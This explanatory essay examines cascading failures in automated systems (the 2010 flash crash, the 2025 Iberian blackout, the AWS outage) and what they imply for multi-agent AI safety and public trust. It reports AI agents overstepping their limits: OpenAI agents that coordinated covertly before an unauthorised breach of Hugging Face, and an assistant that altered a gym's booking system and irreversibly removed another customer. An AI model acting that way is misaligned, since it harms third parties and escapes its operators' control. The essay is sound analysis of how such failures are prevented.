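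The sale still mattered while buyers were scarce. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors trading for longer-term reasons sold more than 80,000 contracts net and bought only about 50,000. Without the program, they would have sold around 45,000. The comparison is rough, since some buyers presumably bought only because the price had dropped.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues used records of individual E-Mini trades to examine the role of the fast traders. They found that these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Traders who never hold more than a few thousand contracts can pass a large sale along but cannot absorb it. On an ordinary day this hardly matters, because a longer-term buyer soon takes the contracts.

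The regulators' 2010 report was also incomplete, because it did not identify the orders of Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the E-Mini. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software detected that further sales were about to set off a cascade of falling prices and suspended trading. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover.

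Pauses had the opposite effect in individual shares. Many market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a share, had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, and these programs stopped at about 2:45. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered less or withdrew, while their customers' sell orders kept arriving. Some orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes, which market makers enter far from the real price to satisfy a duty to quote, so shares traded for as little as one cent and as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

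The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together and gave buyers time to return, whereas the market makers' pauses removed buyers and left the sellers in the market. Each firm protected itself sensibly, but a safeguard that one participant applies alone can remove something the others rely on.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the event as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

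Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth through a grid without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 would absorb only 10 while producing 50, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant set to control voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

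Power had swung back and forth across the grid twice in the preceding half-hour. Operators in Spain and France damped these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures also raised the voltage. The collapse then took less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
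| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–18 | Plants in several regions disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

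Each plant that disconnected to protect itself from high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and more of them disconnected. Spanish rules left almost no room for error, because they let the grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected, and some did so instantly, with no delay to let a brief peak pass.

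Spain had shunt reactors that might have helped, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations temporarily lowered the voltage, and could only reconnect it manually. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery, which many people had proposed as a remedy, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

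The overvoltage that helped bring down the Spanish and Portuguese grids did not count as a violation under the official criteria for classifying incidents. The panel's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal* (2026) records that voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of its nominal value for 16 seconds, but a voltage violation must last more than 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the criteria either.

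There had been many other warnings. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers. Fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for that day than for any other in 2025, and nobody had replaced a generator that became unavailable the night before. During the morning, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. The voltage responded unusually strongly to small changes, which is the kind of behaviour early-warning signals are meant to detect.

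The parties disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed a series of events that went far beyond the N-1 criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single component. Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, which focuses on how the grid was planned and operated. The panel, which had no mandate to assign liability, found weaknesses on both sides. For example, several large conventional generators provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty.

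Red Eléctrica's defence is true but explains little. The Granada transformer carried less power than a single large nuclear reactor produces, and a grid that meets the N-1 criterion is supposed to survive losing such a reactor. The same high voltage caused the later losses, so they were not independent. Removing one component at a time is a poor test of components that all react to the same signal, just as checking agents in pairs can miss a correlation that moves the whole population.

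Nothing stopped the cascade within Spain and Portugal. Load shedding, which automatically disconnects customers, worked as designed in both countries but did not help. It was designed for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. Protective devices on the lines to France kept the failure from spreading, and the rest of Europe was hardly affected. Portugal restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain at about 4 a.m.

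### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Northern Virginia. Many of Amazon's other services depend on it, and some took more than 14 hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the company's mistakes in detail, though nobody outside the company has confirmed the account.

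A computer finds a service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which supplies a numerical address. At Amazon, a program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans that assigned addresses to DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, worked independently to put these plans into effect, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. The failure happened as follows:

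1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, began work, and was then unusually delayed.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor was meanwhile deleting out-of-date plans, and deleted this one. DynamoDB's main address now led nowhere, and the records were in a state that no Enactor could repair.

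Every program followed its instructions. The slow Enactor acted on information that had been correct when it checked but was out of date by the time it acted. The same difficulty makes it hard to record the state of a whole distributed system at one instant. At this stage, the fault was in coordination and not yet runaway feedback. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

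The runaway feedback began when DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, recovered. Amazon rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers, and each server must regularly renew a lease with a program that manages it. These programs needed DynamoDB to renew leases, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When the database came back, so many servers needed new leases that requests timed out before the programs could complete them. The programs then queued the same work again.

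Suppose a manager can process 100 lease requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 servers send one at once. The manager completes the first 1,000. Every later request has expired by the time the manager reaches it, so the server rejoins the back of the queue. The queue stays at 4,000 requests, with a 40-minute wait, and the manager works at full speed without granting another lease. If somebody clears the queue and lets in 900 servers at a time, the manager can serve the remaining 4,000 in about 40 minutes.

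Amazon's engineers did much the same. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming requests at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting the managers, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases by 5:28 a.m.

The backlog then caused a third failure. New virtual machines started before their network settings had arrived, so they failed automatic health checks. The checking system repeatedly removed machines from service and restored them when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays led another safeguard to take whole groups of machines out of service. Engineers switched that safeguard off at 9:36 a.m., and the healthy machines returned to service.

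Engineers had known about this type of collapse since duplicate packets congested the Internet in the 1980s. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a case in DynamoDB itself in September 2015, when storage servers overloaded an internal service by repeating their requests. Engineers had to pause the requests before they could add capacity. Even so, in 2025 AWS had no established procedure for recovering the lease managers.

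Amazon's case shows that closed systems can lose control too. The company had designed all the components, could read all the code and could change any rule, but nobody had worked out what the components would do together after a long interruption.

### Safeguards that set limits

Most of the safeguards in these systems keep the global state away from danger without steering it to a chosen value. Automatic frequency control is an exception, because it steers the alternating current in the European grid towards 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Each participating power station measures the fall and raises its output in proportion.

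Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 MW ready for this purpose, all of it active once the frequency is 0.2 hertz from its target. After a loss of 1,500 MW, the frequency therefore settles no lower than about 49.9 hertz. A slower control then sums the remaining error over time and keeps adding power until the frequency returns to 50 hertz.

This method works well because frequency is an almost ideal order parameter. It is normally the same across the whole grid, so every power station can measure the global state at its own terminals without receiving a message. Voltage differs from place to place, and a correction in one town may not help another, so dozens of local controllers have to correct it. In Spain, many of the plants that could have helped were not set up to do so.

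Load shedding takes over when frequency control is not enough. In Europe it starts at about 49 hertz. On 4 November 2006 the European grid split into three, and the western part lost about 9,000 MW of imports. Automatic devices disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand, which left more than 15 million households without power but kept the rest supplied. Operators rejoined the three parts within 40 minutes. Load shedding, which was useless in 2025, had worked well in 2006 against the danger it was designed for.

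Markets set limits through trading halts and price bands. After the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges began pausing trading in any share whose price moved too far. Since 2013, a price band has also prevented trades too far from a share's recent average price. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 over the past five minutes can trade only between $38 and $42. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. This band would have prevented the 2010 trades at one cent and at $100,000.

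But limits on individual shares can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015 they caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it owns, so when some of those shares stopped trading, it became harder to tell what the fund was worth. Buyers then had reason to hold back, as market makers had in 2010.

Another objection is that a halt can speed up the fall it is meant to stop. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, and Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Suppose a share trades at €94 and the market will close for the day if the price falls to €93. An investor who needs cash today expects to get €96 later if trading continues. If the market closes, the investor will have to borrow, which in effect makes the share worth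 only €83 to them. Waiting is better only if the chance of a closure is below 2/13, or about 15%. As some investors sell, the price approaches €93, a closure becomes more likely, and more investors sell.

In January 2016, China began stopping stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rules that evening and mentioned a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a limit stops trading. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, so we can't tell from this episode how much the limits added to the falls.

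The United States has a similar arrangement with more widely spaced limits, at 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day. Trading stopped at the first limit on four days in March 2020. The index ended three of those days lower than it was when trading stopped, but never reached the second limit. The exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though they were judging their own rules. Nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

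These episodes suggest that the spacing between the thresholds for halting trading matters. In China, once the price had fallen by 5%, a further fall of two points stopped trading until the next day. In the US, it took a further fall of six points after the first halt to stop trading again, and only for another 15 minutes. People have a reason to rush to trade before a halt when it is close, likely and long. The five-second pause of 2010 ended before anyone could have changed plans to avoid it.

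Rate limits, which cap how many requests or actions a system accepts in a given time, have the simplest record of success in these cases. They ended the collapse of Amazon's lease managers, but they turned away legitimate customers for hours, and engineers did not finish removing them until 1:50 p.m. AWS planned two more limits afterwards. One slows incoming work as the queue grows, and the other restricts how much capacity a load balancer (which spreads traffic across machines) can remove when health checks fail. The second limits a safeguard, and a similar limit might have helped in Spain, where hundreds of protective devices could disconnect plants at once and none adjusted for how many plants had already disconnected.

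### When the components are AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists destabilising dynamics among the main dangers of deploying many AI agents together. The paper warns that agents that adapt to one another can produce runaway feedback, endless cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts between states. Agents can also change one another's surroundings so much that what they learned in training no longer applies. The paper cites the 2010 flash crash as one precedent.

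The three failures strongly support the warning about feedback. They also show abrupt shifts, since the Spanish grid went from permitted voltages to total collapse in little more than a minute. Amazon's health checks cycled between removing and restoring machines. Fast, automatic components with simple rules were enough to produce this behaviour, even in systems that professionals had run for decades.

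These cases are weaker evidence about adaptation, which is central to Hammond and colleagues' argument. The selling program, the overvoltage relays and the Enactors followed fixed rules throughout the events, and investigators could read those rules afterwards. Adaptive agents might do worse, because they can develop reactions that nobody has tested. They might also do better. An agent that understood what it was doing might have stopped selling when the buy orders disappeared, instead of continuing to follow trading volume.

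The market makers' behaviour in 2010 is a reason not to rely on that. When their programs paused, intelligent people examined the situation, and many sensibly decided to withdraw. Withdrawing protected their firms but made the market worse. Capable AI agents with the same incentives would probably withdraw too, and if many ran on the same model, they might all do so at the same moment.

At least one documented incident in 2026 involved interacting AI agents. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents coordinated through an improvised message board before their July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (Information Age, 2026) puts the number of agents at 1,200. OpenAI intends to train its models to distrust instructions that other agents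 send outside approved channels.

This loss of control differed from the earlier failures, in which components that were not cooperating made conditions worse for one another. OpenAI's agents shared information, and the group did something its operator had not authorised. Trading halts and rate limits are triggered when a number moves too far or too fast, so agents that coordinate quietly may not trigger them. The incident therefore supports Hammond and colleagues' general concern about groups of agents, but not their specific warning about runaway dynamics. For language-model agents, the evidence for that warning still comes mainly from simulations, such as Qi and Guan's, in which traffic waves formed on a ring road.

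AI agents may also take over the job of keeping other systems under control. Boris Tane, a software entrepreneur whose company is built on the idea, has proposed that agents respond first when an online service fails and call a person only when they cannot fix the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, points out that this makes the agents part of the control system. Hochstein also considers them the most complex software people have ever built, so they may fail in new ways.

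In the Amazon outage, engineers took nearly two hours to start clearing the lease managers' queues, partly because they were being careful not to cause further damage. An agent might have found the remedy in minutes, but it might also have restarted the managers without limiting incoming requests, and the queues would have filled again. Operators could let such agents diagnose freely but cap how many machines they may restart or remove in a given time. AWS now plans a similar cap for its load balancers.

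## What could justify public trust in agent systems?

People in Spain and Portugal kept using the grid after the April 2025 blackout because they had no practical alternative, so their reliance doesn't show that they trust it or that they should. Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make the system deserve it. Either can exist without the other, as when a nervous passenger distrusts a sound aircraft or a fraud victim trusts the fraudster.

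Trusting one agent also differs from trusting what many agents do together. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The user's trust in the assistant was misplaced, because it altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not reverse.

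Now suppose that 200 members have assistants that obey every rule and book the instant a class opens, so that members without an assistant never get a place. Each assistant deserves its owner's trust, but the booking system no longer deserves the trust of the whole membership, and inspecting the assistants one at a time would not reveal the problem.

### Trust between agents and trust by the public

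In the 2005 roadmap, Luck and colleagues wrote that collaboration of any kind "will only succeed if there is trust", especially when computers act for people or organisations. They wanted reputation systems, norms backed by sanctions, and electronic contracts to provide that trust. They also expected long-running self-organising systems to raise concerns about privacy and trustworthiness. The worry is reasonable, because a system that has reorganised itself for years may have little in common with the one its testers approved.

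Reputation and contracts help the participants in a system trust one another, but the people it affects are often not participants. A pensioner whose fund owns shares depends on trading programs without dealing with any of them. Trust among agents can also harm the public. Two firms that divide a market must trust each other not to compete, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

### The argument from lack of control

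The case against trusting large agent populations starts with the meaning of trust. To trust a system is to accept the risk of harm from it because you expect it to stay within certain limits. That expectation is reasonable only if somebody can enforce those limits. Nobody can enforce them on a large population of agents with many different owners, so people should not trust one.

The second step is the weak point. Nobody controls the tides, but sailors rely on them because they are predictable. People also rely on markets and power grids, which nobody can fully control or predict. Operators set limits on these systems, monitor them and repair them when they fail, and for most purposes this has been enough.

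How far this reply extends to AI agents depends on what makes it reasonable to rely on a grid. It is reasonable partly because of the grid's record, since Europe had gone more than 20 years without a blackout as severe as the Iberian one. A run of 100 days without a crash is much weaker evidence that an agent market is reliable. If every day carries the same independent chance of a crash, 100 clean days are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a daily chance of 3%, or roughly one crash a month. The record also becomes much weaker evidence when owners replace the model behind their agents, because groups running different models can behave very differently.

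Trust also depends on whether a failure can be repaired. After the crash of 2010, the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades. But once a million medical records have been published, they can't be made private again, so trust in a system that might leak them has to rest on preventing the leak.

Finally, grids and exchanges both have operators who can halt activity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, finds that no operator has this power where agents meet on the open internet. If a failure spreads through registries and marketplaces that several companies run, no single company can halt it.

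The original argument is therefore too broad, but a narrower version holds. People have no good reason to trust a population of agents that nobody can limit, monitor or repair. An operator who wants the public's trust has to say which limits the system will stay within and give outsiders a reason to believe that it will.

### Setting limits for a robot cloakroom

An assurance case is one way to organise evidence that a system is safe. It is a structured argument that links each safety claim to the tests, proofs and assumptions behind it. This helps the public because critics can challenge a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the operator's word.

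Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, describe a process for building one for a swarm of robots. They point out that existing robot standards cover individual robots but not the behaviour that arises when many robots interact. Their example is a swarm that stores and returns coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages:

1. The developers identify hazards, such as a blocked passage, and state what the swarm as a whole must do to be safe.
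2. They turn these statements into measurable limits, and check the limits by expert review and simulation.
3. They decide what information the robots may use, where to test them and what to measure.
4. They design rules for the individual robots and test how well the swarm performs.
5. They verify the swarm's behaviour against the safety limits.
6. They install the rules on real robots, record where reality differs from the tests, and test again.

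Each stage adds its evidence to the assurance case, and a problem at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. The proposed limits include the following:

| Concern | Limit for the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 metres per second | Fewer than one a day without faults, fewer than two with faults |
| Stationary robots | Fewer than 10% of the swarm outside the delivery area at any time |
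| Speed near guests | Below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres |
| Supervision | One trained person for every 5 to 20 robots |

Numbers like these let an outsider check whether the operator has kept its promise, but some of them need more thought. One limit requires that serious collisions rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. To detect a rise that small, the developers would have to observe about eight million collisions with the fault and as many without it. At one collision a day, each set of observations would take more than 20,000 years.

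The thresholds also reflect what the robots can realistically achieve, which may differ from what the guests would accept. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthiness depends on ethics and regulation as well as safety. Their process does not yet cover robots that learn, and in 2023 they had not applied all of it to any single system. The process also assumes that a developer can rewrite every robot's rules, so it would not be enough for an open system.

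### Five robots and a fire exit

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later applied part of the process in tests of five robots in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random until they found one of three loaded platforms, then carried it to a delivery area. The main safety rule was that no robot should ever enter a zone in front of the fire exit. No more than one robot at a time was supposed to enter the buffer around that zone.

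The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten more realistic ones that included physical forces, and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. The robots broke the rule in all three settings.

| Average time per 200-second run | Realistic simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in front of the fire exit | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
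| One robot in the buffer | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulation predicted that the swarm would fail but underestimated how badly. With two robots in the buffer, it was off by a factor of four. If an operator had promised only that such crowding would be rare, that promise might have held in the simulation but not in the building.

The fire-exit result hardly needs emergence to explain it, although the study presents this as a test of emergent behaviour. The forbidden zone covers about 11% of the floor, and the robots had no instruction to avoid it. If five robots were scattered at random, at least one would be in the zone for about 91 of the 200 seconds. The researchers suggest a simple remedy, which is to put a radio beacon at the exit and have the robots keep away from it. If every robot follows that rule, the whole swarm does too, whatever its size. The limit on stationary robots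 is harder to meet because no robot can satisfy it alone, and because it depends on the size of the swarm. One stationary robot is acceptable in a swarm of a hundred but breaks the limit in a swarm of five.

### How much a proof or a test can cover

The 2024 study also used model checking, a kind of formal verification in which a program examines every state that a model of the system can reach. The program either confirms that a rule always holds or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it, and it found such a sequence for the fire exit.

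The difficulty is the number of states. Each robot in the cloakroom model is in one of six conditions: searching, picking up, dropping off, or avoiding a collision while doing one of these. The researchers reduced the number of states by counting the robots in each condition instead of tracking each robot.

| Robots | States if the model follows each robot | States if it only counts them |
|---|---|---|
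| 5 | 7,776 | 252 |
| 100 | about 10<sup>78</sup> | 97 million |
| 1,000 | about 10<sup>778</sup> | 8.5 trillion |

Counting how many robots are in each condition makes a hundred robots manageable, but it treats robots in the same condition as interchangeable and ignores where they are. That is a serious loss when the rule concerns a fire exit, so the researchers added positions from their simulations, averaged over many runs. The check covered every possibility in the model, but the model contained only what the simulations had shown, so its agreement with them adds little independent support. The trials with real robots are stronger confirmation because separate cameras tracked the robots' positions.

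Statistical testing avoids the problem of counting states, since the developers simply run the system many times. One violation is enough to show that a rule does not always hold. Showing that violations are rare takes far more work:

| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

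Even if all five trials with real robots had succeeded, the swarm might still have failed in almost half of future runs. Simulation makes it easy to do many more runs, but the table then describes only failures in the simulator. When agents have different owners, the runs also have to include the agents that will be present in actual use, and the operator may not know which ones those are.

### Watching the system while it runs

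Because other owners can change their agents after the tests, an operator also has to monitor the running system. Run-time monitoring compares the system's behaviour with its limits and triggers a response when the behaviour gets too close to them. In the cloakroom, software could note every robot that has stood still for ten seconds and send help before a tenth of the swarm is stuck. Like any feedback, this depends on measuring the global state. It also requires enough time to act, and the Spanish grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

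People cannot supply all of this supervision. Under the cloakroom's limits, 100 robots need at least five trained supervisors, and software agents act much faster than these robots. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start approving requests by reflex, often well before anything visibly goes wrong. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors among the decisions to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors in a quiet week and nine of 20 in a busy one, the operator knows that its human oversight is weakest when it is most needed. The public would learn far more from such figures than from a statement that a human is in the loop.

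### What the surveys measure

Opinion polls show how much people trust AI, and in 2026 most Americans were uneasy. Several polls asked about the pace of AI development, including Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov's survey (2026), and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders give more figures from the AP-NORC poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

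| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US adults | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, Americans | 9–11 May | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 US adults | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The AP-NORC figures have a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Small differences between the polls mean little, partly because the polls offered different answers. In the Pew survey, 16% said they were not sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll cover almost all respondents.

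In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

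Meanwhile, people were using AI more. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 38% of 1,090 adults surveyed in November 2025 said they never used AI in everyday life, down from 51% that April. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found in March 2026 that use had risen while trust remained low. A company's growing number of users therefore does not prove that the public trusts it.

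All these questions are about AI in general, not interacting agents. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs or electricity bills. Quinnipiac asked how often people could trust information generated by AI, which concerns the accuracy of answers. The AP-NORC question about human control comes closest, but "human control" could mean a person who approves one agent's purchases or a regulator who can halt a whole market.

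A more useful survey would describe a particular system, such as an insurance market in which agents negotiate for both sides, and ask people what they would let an agent do there. After a system-wide failure, researchers would ask the same people whether they still used the system and, separately, whether they thought its operator could prevent another failure. The answers would measure how much people trusted the market, but judging whether it deserved that trust would still require evidence of the kind the cloakroom's developers collected.

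### Who answers for harm that no single agent caused

People may be more willing to trust a system if they know who will answer for the damage when it fails. Reid and colleagues distinguish several reasons why investigators may be unable to identify the agent responsible. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but too complicated to show which step was decisive. In the hardest case, no single step was decisive because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

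Suppose a supplier produces 1,000 boxes of a medicine each week for 100 hospitals that need ten each. After a rumour of a shortage, every hospital's purchasing agent orders 12. The supplier fills the orders as they arrive. The first 83 hospitals get all they asked for, the next gets four boxes, and the last 16 get none, although there was enough for everyone. No single order deprived those 16, because they would still have received nothing if any one of the first 83 hospitals had ordered only ten.

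Making every owner answer for its own agent does not settle this case, because ordering two spare boxes is hardly misconduct. The hospitals could share the cost of the shortage equally, which would compensate the losers but do little to prevent a repeat. The supplier was better placed to prevent one, because it saw all the orders and could have limited each hospital to ten boxes until the rumour passed. It seems fair to hold responsible whoever could see the total and act on it, provided everyone knew this beforehand. But a supplier with that duty might turn away new customers or demand more information from all its customers.

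Reid and colleagues similarly advise organisations to assign responsibility in advance, either to a system's owner or to the person who approves its actions, so that responsibility does not depend on finding a single culprit. They also recommend keeping detailed logs and giving each agent a permanent identity tied to a named person. Without these, an owner whose agent caused harm could claim that nobody was at fault. Tying agents to named people is difficult on the open internet, because no authority can make every owner register their agents.

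### What official guidance asks for in 2026

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and monitor them continuously. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they also want people to approve high-impact actions. In a passage quoted by the technology company TinyFish, they tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency. Much the same standard makes it reasonable to rely on a power grid.

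Singapore's regulator, IMDA, updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) the same month, and it now covers risks that arise between agents, including collusion and conflicting goals. For example, a company's customer-service agent might offer refunds that its revenue-protection agent then blocks. IMDA warns that testing each agent individually cannot predict how they will behave together, and that testing is even harder when some of the agents belong to other organisations. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

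The Australian study by Reid and colleagues, published in August, deals most directly with whole populations of agents. It offers organisations a choice of safeguards and creates no legal duties. The safeguards it can offer depend on who governs the agents. *When AI agents interact*, from Australia's National AI Centre, summarises the advice for agents under shared rules.

| Who governs the agents | What trust can rest on | Safeguards for the population |
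|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its knowledge of its own agents | Test the whole system with deliberate faults; cap the number of agents; make sure that stopping an agent also stops any it has started |
| Several organisations under shared rules | The agreement and whoever enforces it | Agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation before the agents interact |
| No common authority | Verified identity, or past behaviour that agents can fake | Common identities, monitoring of the population and halts across platforms, all still missing |

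Where there is no common authority, the remaining advice is for each organisation to protect itself by treating unknown agents as untrustworthy, limiting what its own agents can do, and deciding in advance when they should withdraw. This is sensible for one organisation, but if many follow it, they could all withdraw at once, as many market makers did in 2010. A halt that stopped everyone together might avoid this. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange one, and that it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator who triggered it.
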